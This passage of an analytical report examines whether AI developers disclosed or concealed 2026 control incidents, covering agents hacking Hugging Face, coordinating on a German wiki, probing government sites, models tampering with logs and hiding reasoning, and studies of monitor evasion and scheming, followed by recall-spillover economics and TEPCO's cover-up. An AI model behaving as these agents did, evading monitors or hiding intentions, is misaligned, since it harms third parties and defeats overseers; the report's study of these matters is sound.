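OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concluded from the dates that OpenAI could have responded earlier. According to The News International's *How did OpenAI miss its own agent going rogue?*, Reuters' sources said that OpenAI's tests sometimes produced more data than its monitors could handle and that staff had found some monitoring systems disconnected. OpenAI said the account contained "several inaccuracies".

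OpenAI asked METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research to review the incident independently, but only the events of July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune (2026). Those dates cover the break-in but none of the three earlier warnings. OpenAI published those warnings in its own report, but the review's narrow scope left the company as the only source on how its staff had responded to them.

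### The German wiki

If any developer kept an incident quiet in 2026, the most likely case involves DseWiki, a largely dormant German site for programmers that anyone could edit. OpenAI agents working on web-research tasks used it to share answers and advice, including ways around the company's restrictions. Willison (2026) gives the dates in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. The agents began posting on May 24, and on June 2 a moderator who thought the posts were spam started deleting them. In the week from June 16 the agents made about 13,000 edits, and when they noticed the deletions they created backup pages. The activity stopped on June 22, apart from a short burst on July 1 and 2.

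Outside researchers, including the head of the safety non-profit Nightingale, found the posts in late August and published their findings on September 4. The same day, Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. In NDTV's syndicated version, *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, four people familiar with the matter say that some investigators wanted to look more widely at such behaviour, but that others in the company, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

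Nolan (2026) also reports, in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, that unnamed employees described pressure from executives to keep quiet. A denial about lawyers does not address that claim. OpenAI confirmed on September 5 that the agents were its own but didn't say when it had found out.

OpenAI may have known about the activity on the wiki before the Hugging Face break-in. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, points to visits to the wiki from OpenAI's internet addresses just before the activity stopped. If he is right, OpenAI took about ten weeks to give notice. But the visits show only that some employees had looked at the pages. The June 27 alert illustrates that OpenAI staff could see a message board and miss its importance.

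Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. But the European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so OpenAI may have filed it before the story broke or only afterwards.

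Willison found a cover-up hard to believe because the evidence was on public websites. That would deter a company from hiding an incident if it expected someone to look. But the posts were public for three months, under user names such as "OpenAIResearcher", before anyone outside the company recognised them, and the researchers found them only because they were searching for stray agents. In July, a developer could reasonably have thought exposure was unlikely, though it would have been wrong. Fortune (2026) reported within days that researchers had found several more sites with similar traces.

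### What the companies called it

Reframing means describing an incident truthfully but making it seem smaller than it was. It is harder to establish than lateness, because a reader has to compare the wording with what happened, and some of the mild wording from 2026 was accurate.

Meta said a "misconfiguration" had inadvertently let its model onto the internet. This correctly explained how the model got out, and Irregular's spokesperson backed it. Fried and Sabin (2026) similarly write in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the year's incidents.

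But a misconfiguration doesn't always explain why a model attacked a stranger once it was out. If testers told the model that every machine it could reach was part of an exercise, and it met no sign to the contrary, the faulty set-up explains nearly everything. If the model had good evidence that it was dealing with real people and carried on anyway, the set-up explains only how it got the opportunity.

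Anthropic's review of October 23 describes how Mythos 5 used its false identities on a real person, who maintained software on GitHub (a site where programmers share code), after its first attempts failed in a test run by the AI Security Institute. Anthropic said that it was "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack", even after telling the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real developers. A configuration error could not explain why the model persisted.

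The explanation a developer gives for an incident affects whether models are withdrawn. A misconfiguration affects only one test, so an operator can correct it and keep every model on sale. A tendency to press on regardless is a trait of the model, and other models in its family may share it. When both explanations are partly true, a developer with a model family to protect has a reason to lead with the misconfiguration, and it can do so without saying anything false.

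In July, OpenAI acknowledged that the Hugging Face break-in was serious, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The headline of the company's own first statement was milder. In it, OpenAI (2026) announced that it and Hugging Face had partnered "to address security incident during model evaluation", without mentioning that an OpenAI model had attacked Hugging Face.

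The August technical report then called the misbehaviour an "outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". That description fits the scale of the break-in, which had no known precedent, but it fits the conduct behind it less well. OpenAI's agents had also built a message board and traded ways to cheat on the German wiki, during ordinary research tasks that involved no hacking. If Reuters' sources are right, some officials already knew this when the report came out. The report does acknowledge that all leading models cheat on tasks to some degree and that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the incident.

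OpenAI was unusually open in disclosing that a different internal model, which regained administrator access to the company's systems on July 19, came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra. It added that the two had received different post-training (the later training that adapts a base model). OpenAI began releasing Astra the following week. The difference is relevant because much of a model's behaviour takes shape in post-training, but outsiders couldn't check how much the two models had in common. The AI Security Institute's later results were worse for Astra than for two predecessors, which is some reason to doubt that post-training had resolved the concern.

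Other statements were accurate but told readers very little. OpenAI said of the Medicare breach that its models "took actions we did not intend", which could describe anything from a minor mistake to a break-in. On September 25 it said that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways and that it had found no evidence of a compromise. The same day, Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. OpenAI's statement could still be true, since the reported attack failed.

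According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI treated the wiki incident as misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developers intended) and the Hugging Face one as a security incident, for which there were established procedures. The Next Web accepts the distinction, since only Hugging Face suffered a security breach. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agents' tampering with the wiki amounted to a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed. Whichever view is right, the classification determined which procedure applied, and OpenAI had no set procedure for disclosing misalignment.

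### What a quiet patch does to a model

Developers routinely correct their models. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, which are cases where a model earns a high score in training in a way its designers didn't intend, such as by copying the answer. Nobody would expect a public notice for each one, but a developer could patch an alarming behaviour in the same way and tell nobody outside the company.

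Suppose an agent sometimes switches off its own activity log. Engineers build practice situations like the ones where this happened and run the model through them many times. An automated grader gives a low score to any attempt that tampers with the log. After each batch, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to make high-scoring attempts more likely, until the model rarely switches off the log.

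However, the grader scores only what it can observe, so a model that no longer tends to switch off logs gets the same score as one that now does it only in situations unlike the practice ones. The procedure also doesn't identify why the model switched off logs.

Retraining can also destroy evidence, because unless the developer keeps the old weights, nobody can rerun the incident on the model that caused it. The logs may survive, but they can't show whether the model would have done the same under different instructions. OpenAI avoided this problem after the Hugging Face break-in by moving saved versions of the affected models into restricted storage.

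Retraining one model doesn't change the others that the developer has already built from the same base. Finding all of those related models also takes work. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the internal research family behind the break-in by July 23, and that it stopped training and running models derived from that family on July 25. On July 29 it found and shut down one more little-used version. If OpenAI needed almost a week to find the last version of its own models, an outside inspector would be unlikely to find every version without the company's help.

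That shutdown is also the closest any developer came in 2026 to withdrawing a whole model family over a model's own conduct. OpenAI lost research time but no sales, because the main model was an internal prototype it never meant to release.

A developer can instead leave the weights alone and change what surrounds the model, such as its standing instructions, its network access or the software that screens its actions. After the break-in, OpenAI tested how often its models compromised infrastructure during hacking evaluations. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This is good news for ChatGPT's users, although OpenAI designed the test itself and the reduction may sometimes be smaller. The underlying model is unchanged, so anyone who runs it without those protections gets the original behaviour.

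The weeks before the break-in show that repairing a server can leave the models' habits unchanged. By July 6, OpenAI had closed the routes that its agents had used to reach the internet and take over the server. On July 8, agents that had trained while the first message board existed found a new way to leave notes for one another.

### Does training remove a behaviour or hide it?

Three experiments from 2025 tested this directly. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025), mostly at OpenAI, studied a model that wrote out its reasoning before acting and could cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a test pass without solving the problem. A weaker model caught 95 percent of the cheating when it read this reasoning and 60 percent when it saw only the actions.

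The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the training score, so the model lost points whenever its reasoning showed an intention to cheat. With light training against the monitor, the model became more honest and more capable. With heavier training, it still cheated at a significant rate but had learned to evade the monitor by keeping the intention out of its reasoning.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found behaviour consistent with scheming (secretly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) in several leading models, according to a copy of OpenAI's post kept by the Longterm Wiki. They then trained models to reason from written rules against deception before acting, as described in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They counted covert actions, such as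 secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose, in 26 evaluations that differed from the training.

The rate of covert action by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. At the lower rate, an agent that met a million such situations would still act covertly about 4,000 times. The researchers also couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising tests. The models' reasoning often included remarks that they were probably being tested. When the researchers altered that awareness, the models' behaviour changed too, with more covert action when they didn't think they were in a test.

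In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on real programming exercises. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of runs. Standard safety training, based on chat conversations, made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Safety training on a wider range of situations worked better.

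The experiments deliberately placed models in tempting situations, so the percentages don't carry over to products. The results do suggest that retraining is usually better than nothing and that broader retraining works better. On this evidence, the most dangerous approach is to train against the signal that revealed the problem, because the developer can then lose its way of checking whether the problem remains.

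In 2026, OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face break-in found that models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with records of their cheating. The reviewers knew because it was plain in the models' written reasoning. According to Nolan, OpenAI reported that this reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour in Astra. A developer that quietly patched a model like Astra would therefore have more trouble confirming that the patch had worked.

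No published case shows a developer retraining a model to remove an alarming behaviour and hiding that it had occurred. The wiki incident comes closest. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down on June 22. If so, the company dealt with the problem without telling the public for more than two months. But stopping a set of agents is not retraining, and the burst of edits in July suggests that the fix was incomplete. The lack of a documented case is weak reassurance, because outsiders would not know about a successful quiet patch.

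### OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's October reports

On September 16, twelve days after the wiki story broke, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment, along with six incidents it had not reported before. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation have no fixed deadline. Employees who think an incident should be disclosed can go to senior leadership if their colleagues overrule them.

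A company might have preferred to keep some of the six incidents to itself. An unreleased model from the Astra family had written instructions to ignore messages from its developers into summaries of its own work, and OpenAI identified 27 such summaries. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing data. Other models had uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI published it.

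OpenAI warned that the six incidents it revealed were individual cases and didn't show how often misalignment occurs, according to *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026). The warning is reasonable, but it means the list can't show whether the company's models are getting better or worse.

The framework's weakest point is the track without a deadline, because it generally covers complex cases that involve third parties. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches would probably both have belonged there. If Fischer and Presta are right about the one-month delay, OpenAI already knew about the Medicare breach on September 16, but did not include it among the six incidents. The public learned of it eight days later from the Australian prime minister. OpenAI may have left it out because it was still investigating or waiting for the Australian government, and the framework would permit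 either. Even so, anyone who took the six incidents as a full account of what OpenAI knew on September 16 would have been mistaken.

Anthropic's report on the Philadelphia tip is better evidence that developers will sometimes report what they could have kept quiet. Nobody had complained and the tip had caused no apparent harm, but the company told the police and published the case two days later. The decision may have been easier because the model involved, Haiku 4.5, was a small one. The Mythos 5 review concerned a far more powerful model and included the damaging detail that the company had struggled to turn it back. But the AI Security Institute had run that test, so an outside body could already have known.

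### What disclosure cost

No government or customer is known to have forced a released model off the market because of any disclosure in the table. OpenAI faced the most trouble. Fifteen US states demanded that it preserve evidence about the Hugging Face break-in, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating. The EU's AI Office opened an inquiry after judging the company's report on the incident insufficient. Yet OpenAI began releasing Astra six weeks after it admitted responsibility for the break-in.

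On July 23, two US representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security. The bill named the Hugging Face incident as an example, but its draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face had disclosed anything, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI's openness about the incident therefore helped the sponsors make their case but didn't give them the idea.

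Neither the Associated Press nor Fischer and Presta mention any penalty for Google, Meta or Anthropic over their break-ins. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US law against hacking requires proof that someone meant to gain unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an AI system acts by itself. In September all four companies signed a voluntary White House accord on controls and audits. The only forced suspension of 2026, of Fable 5, came after Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, not after a developer reported its own model's conduct.

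This suggests that companies in 2026 had less to fear from reporting than the invented figures for a family-wide withdrawal assumed. The sharpest criticism also went to companies that had been slow to report. Albanese complained about the delay, and the wiki became a scandal mainly because of what OpenAI hadn't said. But the record includes only the incidents that came out. If developers disclose the cases they expect to do them little harm, reporting will look low-risk even if disclosing a really alarming incident would do them serious damage.

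### What staff told Axios

In November 2026, Axios reported warnings from inside Anthropic and OpenAI, based on more than two dozen sources. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, staff said that some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. They described internal models that hid how they had reached an answer, or gave misleading explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. The sources said that in some tests the systems had been difficult, and at times impossible, to control. Some wanted new training to stop, and some feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

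OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price on the day the article appeared, but the coverage doesn't link the fall to the article.

The sources were anonymous, and IBTimes UK does not report them describing any particular incident that either company had hidden. Much of what they described also resembles behaviour that OpenAI had disclosed in September, so their warnings are better evidence of disagreement over how serious the problem is than of concealment. The warnings are still relevant to how long a secret would last. The earlier calculation assumed that each person who knew of an incident had a 2 percent chance of talking about it. More than two dozen people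 spoke to Axios for a single story about what they had seen at work, and at companies of this size that could still be a small fraction of those who knew.

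## Do rivals gain from making an incident look worse?

A developer that reports an incident informs its competitors at the same time as its customers. If a competitor could win business by making the incident sound worse than it was, developers would have one more reason to keep quiet. But an incident can hurt competitors as well as help them. Customers may switch to a rival, which economists call the switching effect or competitive effect. They may also decide that no company's product is safe and buy less from the whole industry, which economists call contagion or negative spillover.

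A rival gains from exaggerating an incident only if it wins more business than it loses. In an invented example, a developer sells $20 billion of AI services a year and its rival sells $10 billion. The rival spreads an inflated account of an incident. This drives away a tenth of the developer's business, and two-fifths of that goes to the rival, adding $0.8 billion a year to its sales. If the same account also scares off 8 percent of the rival's own business, the rival loses $0.8 billion and gains nothing overall.

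New laws can further reduce what a rival gains from the alarm. Suppose the alarm also adds a 5 percent chance that a government suspends every company's models for a year. A suspension would cost the rival its $10 billion of sales, so its expected loss is $0.5 billion. With that added loss, it would break even if only 3 percent of its customers left.

### Toys, cars and painkillers

Toy recalls in 2007 suggest that one company's safety problem can also reduce its rivals' sales. That year the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, up from 152 in 2006. Most of the recalled toys contained too much lead, and nearly all of those came from China. In *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009) studied monthly sales of infant and preschool toys from January 2005 to December 2007, concentrating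 on the Christmas season. Where a manufacturer had recalled a type of toy, its Christmas sales of that type were about 30 percent lower. Manufacturers with no recalls also sold about 25 percent less than in 2005.

Toy fashions change every year, so it is hard to say what sales would have been without the recalls. The economists point out that book sales were flat in 2007 and video game sales rose by about 43 percent, so a general slump is an unlikely explanation. The version of the study published in 2012 counts 212 recalls instead of 276 but still finds large losses for manufacturers that had recalled nothing. The likely reason is that most of the industry shared the practice that caused the fault, and shoppers knew it. In an October 2007 poll, 45 percent of American adults said they would avoid toys from China.

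Recalling one type of toy did not reduce the manufacturer's sales of its other types, and sales of those types were higher than at competitors with no recalls. Large companies may have promoted their unaffected lines, or shoppers may not have known, for example, that Mattel makes Fisher-Price toys.

Abhishek Borah and Gerard Tellis found a similar pattern for cars in *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media*. They used software to judge the tone of daily posts about 48 models from Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Chrysler on more than 1,000 websites, over 18 months that included a series of recalls. When Toyota recalled a car, complaints about Honda and Nissan rose too. According to the University of Washington's *Social media amplifies damage of product recalls to firms' rivals, too* (2015), the online talk after a recall cost an innocent rival an average of $7.3 million in market value over six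 days, a small sum for companies of that size. The damage was greater when the recalled car was a bestseller and the rival's was not.

Chrysler was the exception. Complaints about its cars fell after a Toyota recall, and its sales and market value rose for a time. Borah and Tellis attribute this to country of origin, since buyers thought of Toyota as Japanese and Chrysler as American. That explanation is tentative because the study included only one American company, but it fits the toy results, where customers spread the blame to companies that seemed similar.

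Even rivals that gain customers may prefer not to talk about the fault. In *How Do Brands Change Their Advertising Spending*, Fang, Astvansh and colleagues (2024) studied Volkswagen's recall of its New Sagitar in China in October 2014. They tracked weekly advertising for 62 competing models in 308 regions over 31 weeks and looked for a sudden change at the date of the recall. Rivals halved their total advertising, spending 25 percent more on advertisements about price but 71 percent less on those about quality. Their sales rose by 35.3 percent on average, and rivals that advertised more gained less. The researchers think quality advertisements led buyers to wonder whether the rival's car had the same problem.

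Rivals sometimes gain from making an incident look worse. When Toyota recalled cars with a sticking accelerator pedal in 2010, General Motors offered Toyota owners incentives to switch and promised them "peace of mind". Some of the brands GM advertised most heavily used the same pedal.

Drugs are the closest parallel to a family of AI models, because drugs in one class work the same way and may share a side effect. In September 2004 Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx after tests showed that long use raised the risk of heart attacks. Two drugs of the same class, Bextra and Celebrex, stayed on sale. Collins, Simon and Tennyson (2013), in *Drug withdrawals and the utilization of therapeutic substitutes*, compared each state's prescriptions before and after the withdrawal under Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes. Bextra prescriptions fell by 52 percent, while Celebrex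 prescriptions rose by about 16 percent.

Celebrex's gain did not last. In April 2005 Pfizer, which sold both remaining drugs, withdrew Bextra at the Food and Drug Administration's request, and the agency called for its strongest warning on Celebrex. Prescriptions for Celebrex then fell by more than they had risen. Some patients switched to older painkillers outside the class, and prescriptions for ordinary anti-inflammatories rose by nearly 9 percent after the Vioxx withdrawal.

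Vioxx was an unusually large case, but other drug withdrawals had broadly similar effects. *Spillover effects of prescription drug withdrawals* (Cawley and Rizzo, 2008) examined withdrawals in six drug classes between 1997 and 2001 and found stronger evidence of harm to the remaining drugs than of benefit. An earlier study by Dranove and Olsen, summarised by Collins and colleagues, covered 18 pieces of bad news about prescription drugs. Competitors' sales did not change significantly, but their share prices fell. Dranove and Olsen suspected that investors expected tighter regulation of the whole industry.

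### Why airlines don't advertise each other's crashes

Airlines compete on fares, routes and comfort, but they hardly ever claim to be safer than a competitor, even one that has just had a crash. Studies of share prices suggest one reason. *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998) found that airlines did better after a rival's crash the more their markets overlapped with the rival's, but that crashes also did some damage to other airlines in general. *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* (Ho, Qiu and Tang, 2013) found that rivals gained when a crash killed few people and lost when it killed many.

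Given that second finding, an airline that makes a rival's minor accident sound major may hurt itself, because the public's reaction to minor accidents helps rival airlines and its reaction to major ones hurts them.

Fear of retaliation is another reason for rivals not to advertise on safety. *Mutual forbearance, representativeness heuristic and airline safety* covers crashes between 1984 and 1997 and finds that no large carrier seems to have started a price war with a large rival after the rival's crash. "Mutual forbearance" means that companies that compete in many markets avoid attacking each other, because each can hit back in all of them. The large carriers also had little to gain, since passengers did not switch between them after a crash. Small carriers raised their fares after a small rival's crash, perhaps because they expected to gain its customers. The evidence is about fares,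 so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

Any airline may have the next crash, and many fly the same types of aircraft. An airline that boasted about its safety after a rival's crash would invite comparisons at a bad time. Airlines' restraint therefore doesn't depend on their being unusually decent to one another, and it might not last if one were clearly safer than the rest.

Boeing's rivals gained in the stock market after a series of incidents that the public could easily blame on Boeing. Cró, Moutinho and Martins (2025), in *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing*, studied eight nonfatal events in the first half of 2024, including the loss of a door panel from an Alaska Airlines plane in flight. Boeing's shares fell, while those of Airbus and Embraer rose. The 55 listed airlines in the study showed no significant reaction overall, but shares fell at those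 with mostly Boeing fleets. In AI, the equivalent would be companies that have built their products on the model of the developer at fault.

### Would exaggeration pay in AI?

Customers can switch AI models more easily than an airline can replace its aircraft. A business that reaches a model over the internet can often switch its software to a competitor's, and a person with a chatbot subscription can open another app. Agents are harder to replace because a business that has tested one on its own systems has to test its replacement too. A business that has just read about a rogue agent may decide to do without agents for a while, which helps no developer.

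Attacking a rival over an incident is riskier when companies share suppliers. Irregular ran the tests behind both Meta's and Google's break-ins, and both companies had to admit to them after Anthropic disclosed its own. If either had used Anthropic's disclosure to advertise its own reliability, it would have looked much like General Motors with its accelerator pedals.

Developers across the industry also use similar training methods. OpenAI has said that all leading models cheat on tasks to some degree, though it had an interest in saying so. If it is right, it is sensible for customers to become suspicious of every developer after one incident.

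Rivals are most tempted to exaggerate an incident when the penalty falls on one company alone. The Fable 5 order left Anthropic's competitors free to sell their models. By contrast, a law such as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would bind every large developer, and Gary Marcus's call for a recall of open-ended agents covered the whole industry. A rival would therefore gain more by privately lobbying officials about a particular model than by frightening the public about AI in general. Because that lobbying is private, the most profitable exaggeration would also be the hardest for outsiders to see.

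Some companies have less to fear from contagion. A developer in another country whose products look different and whose government is unlikely to copy the restriction may be in a position similar to Chrysler's after a Toyota recall. Companies that sell monitoring or security for AI systems can gain no matter which developer is at fault.

### What AI companies have said about one another

In 2026, the clearest public attack by one AI executive on a competitor's safety was about deaths, not a control incident. On January 20, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, told his followers on X not to let their loved ones use ChatGPT. According to NDTV's *Don't let your loved ones use it*, he was sharing a post that blamed ChatGPT for nine deaths since 2022, five of them suicides.

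Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered within hours. He called the cases "tragic and complicated" and said that almost a billion people used ChatGPT, some of whom might be in very fragile mental states. He then criticized Musk's own companies. The Independent's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman clash over ChatGPT murder-suicide* (2026) reports that he raised safety problems with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He also brought up the sexual images that Grok had made of people without their consent, according to Firstpost's *'Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT'* (2026).

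Musk's advice went further than the evidence he shared. Some of ChatGPT's almost one billion users would take their own lives in any year even if the chatbot had no effect on their risk, so we can't tell from a count of nine deaths how dangerous it is. We can't conclude that it's safe either, because the count covers only cases that became public. Altman's reply was the kind of retaliation that airlines avoid by keeping quiet, but the prospect of it didn't deter Musk. The two men also have a long personal and legal feud, so commercial advantage may not have been Musk's main motive.

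Anthropic responded to the Fable 5 order by saying that OpenAI's models could do the same, arguing that its own fault was ordinary. That is closer to spreading the blame than to exaggerating a rival's incident.

No rival is known to have inflated an incident to force a model's withdrawal. The nearest case is the Fable 5 order, because Amazon's researchers supplied the finding behind it and Amazon sells its own models. But Amazon has also invested billions in Anthropic and resells Claude to its cloud customers, so the suspension hurt it too. Anthropic disputed how much the finding mattered, but that does not show Amazon overstated it. Private briefings to officials rarely become public, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

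### Do developers exaggerate their own dangers?

Some critics accuse developers of the opposite, overstating the dangers of their own models to attract attention or to win rules that suit them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, saying it spread fear to bend regulation to its own advantage. He also held the company largely responsible for a wave of state AI laws that he thought were hurting start-ups. A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar complaint after Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude for espionage. He thought such warnings were really meant to regulate openly published models out of the market.

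The charge is partly reasonable. A large developer can afford lawyers, audits and safety teams that a start-up can't, so a costly rule may hurt its smaller competitors more. Customers who hear that a model is dangerously good at hacking also learn that it is capable. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because of possible misuse, and many researchers called this a publicity stunt. The company released the full model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

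Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Sacks that the company had supported a California law that exempted developers with revenue below $500 million a year. Critics of Sacks noted that he was a technology investor with interests of his own. Neither point settles whether the warnings are true, because a company can have a selfish reason to publicise a real danger, and an official to dismiss one.

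The control incidents of 2026 fit poorly with the charge that developers use their models' misbehaviour as advertising. A developer that wanted the publicity would not have waited for a newspaper to ask, as Google did, or for a prime minister to announce the breach, as OpenAI did over the Medicare portal. A model that can find software flaws is easier to sell than one that files false tips with the police, so it seems reasonable to be more sceptical of a developer that describes how powerful its model is than of one that admits the model ignored its instructions.

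If officials came to believe the charge, they would be less likely to withdraw a model over a report they took for advertising. The developer would therefore risk less by reporting, but the report would also do less good, because nobody would act on it.

### How expected exaggeration makes candour dearer

Expecting rivals to exaggerate an incident can deter a developer from reporting it, even if the developer has no proof that they will when it makes the decision. In the earlier example of the $20 billion model family, with a 35 percent chance of exposure, reporting cost $6.1 billion on average and hiding cost $4.55 billion.

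Suppose alarm from rivals raises the chance of withdrawal from 0.3 to 0.4 after a self-report, and from 0.6 to 0.7 after an exposed cover-up. The expected cost is now $8.1 billion for reporting and $5.25 billion for hiding. The advantage of hiding grows from $1.55 billion to $2.85 billion, because rivals can exaggerate every reported incident but can exaggerate a hidden one only if it comes out. Hiding is now cheaper whenever the chance of exposure is below 0.54, up from 0.47. For a single model worth $1 billion, that threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.29, so a developer that put the chance of exposure at 0.27 would switch from reporting to hiding.

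The result depends on what rivals attack. If exaggeration made withdrawal a fifth more likely both after a report and after exposure, the threshold would hardly move. If rivals attacked only cover-ups, and this raised the chance of withdrawal after exposure to 0.8, the threshold would fall to 0.36. An industry habit of criticising concealment but not disclosure would therefore encourage reporting, even if companies adopted it for selfish reasons.

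### What keeps claims in proportion

A developer can limit exaggeration by publishing a full account early. A vague statement, like OpenAI's about the Medicare breach, leaves rivals free to suggest the worst. Borah advises companies to give the public relevant information quickly after a recall. He and Tellis found that advertisements apologising for a recall harmed both the company and its rivals by drawing more attention to the crisis.

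Shared definitions also help, because under the October guidance a rival could not accurately call a prompt injection a control incident. But "control incident" covers anything from a lapse inside a sealed test to the break-in at Hugging Face, so a rival could use the same alarming label for both unless reports also state severity in a standard way. US law lets a company sue a competitor over false advertising, but a true statement about a minor incident can still mislead.

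Independent investigation has a measurable effect on share prices in aviation. Cró and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Krieger and Chen, which found that aircraft makers' shares fell just after a crash, then kept falling if the manufacturer might have been at fault and recovered if it was not. Investors evidently changed their minds once they knew more about the cause. The METR and Redwood Research review of the Hugging Face break-in played a similar role for OpenAI, within its narrow scope.

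Careful attribution matters most when nobody has confirmed which company's model was responsible. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Transluce, 2026), Cable, Chiu and colleagues describe 899 requests that agents made to Library and Archives Canada on May 28 and June 9 while looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of the requests contained attacks instead of ordinary searches, and all thirteen apparently failed.

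The researchers wrote that "we do not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI", although they saw similarities to activity they had already traced to the company. The agents had used the same Portuguese web archive to reach the site, searched for obscure information in the same aggressive way, and probed for security flaws, but another developer's agents might do the same if given a similar task.

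The evidence about the US Department of Education was stronger. On June 17, agents made more than 200,000 requests to one of its sites, and over 10,000 of those requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". In 99.6 percent of the tagged requests, the search terms matched one question in a public test of web research. Google had written that test, so a careless or hostile reader could have blamed Google. The researchers used the test to infer what the agents were trying to do, not who ran them.

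Their caution allowed OpenAI to respond without conceding the point. Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian govt website* reports that the company was reviewing the findings and had given Canadian officials an initial briefing. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said it had no indication that anyone had compromised government systems.

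## What happened in other fields when reporting a fault meant a shutdown?

No published case shows an AI developer weighing a report against the loss of a whole model family, but power companies, governments and farmers have faced similar choices. A cracked part can keep a reactor offline for months, a cluster of sick people can lead other countries to block a nation's exports, and one infected cow can lead officials to destroy a herd.

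### Tokyo Electric's hidden cracks

On August 29, 2002, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) announced that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the country's largest utility, had falsified reports of its voluntary inspections for years. At 13 of its 17 reactors, TEPCO had falsified records and tried to hide cracks in the shroud, a steel cylinder around the reactor core, according to Nuke Info Tokyo's *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups*.

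According to TEPCO's later account, a 1989 inspection found cracks in a steam dryer, which removes water from steam before it reaches the turbine. TEPCO told the ministry about the serious cracks a month later, but falsified the date of discovery, kept no record of welding three cracks, and told staff of the American manufacturer General Electric (GE) to revise their inspection report. After finding a crack in an emergency cooling pipe in 1993, TEPCO fitted four clamps and painted them black to hide them.

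According to TEPCO, NISA concluded that none of the 29 cases it reviewed had a serious direct effect on plant safety. The rules at the time help explain why a utility would hide harmless cracks. Japan had no agreed standard for deciding when a reactor could safely keep running with a small crack, so a utility that reported one could expect a long and costly stoppage. Japan adopted a standard only after the scandal.

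In 2012, after the Fukushima disaster, TEPCO admitted to a "latent fear" that regulators would require a shutdown until it had improved its defences against severe accidents, according to DW's *Fukushima report faults TEPCO*. It had also worried that new safety measures would alarm people living near its plants. The admission is direct evidence that fear of a shutdown affected what the company would acknowledge, though it concerns a different failure and doesn't explain the falsified records.

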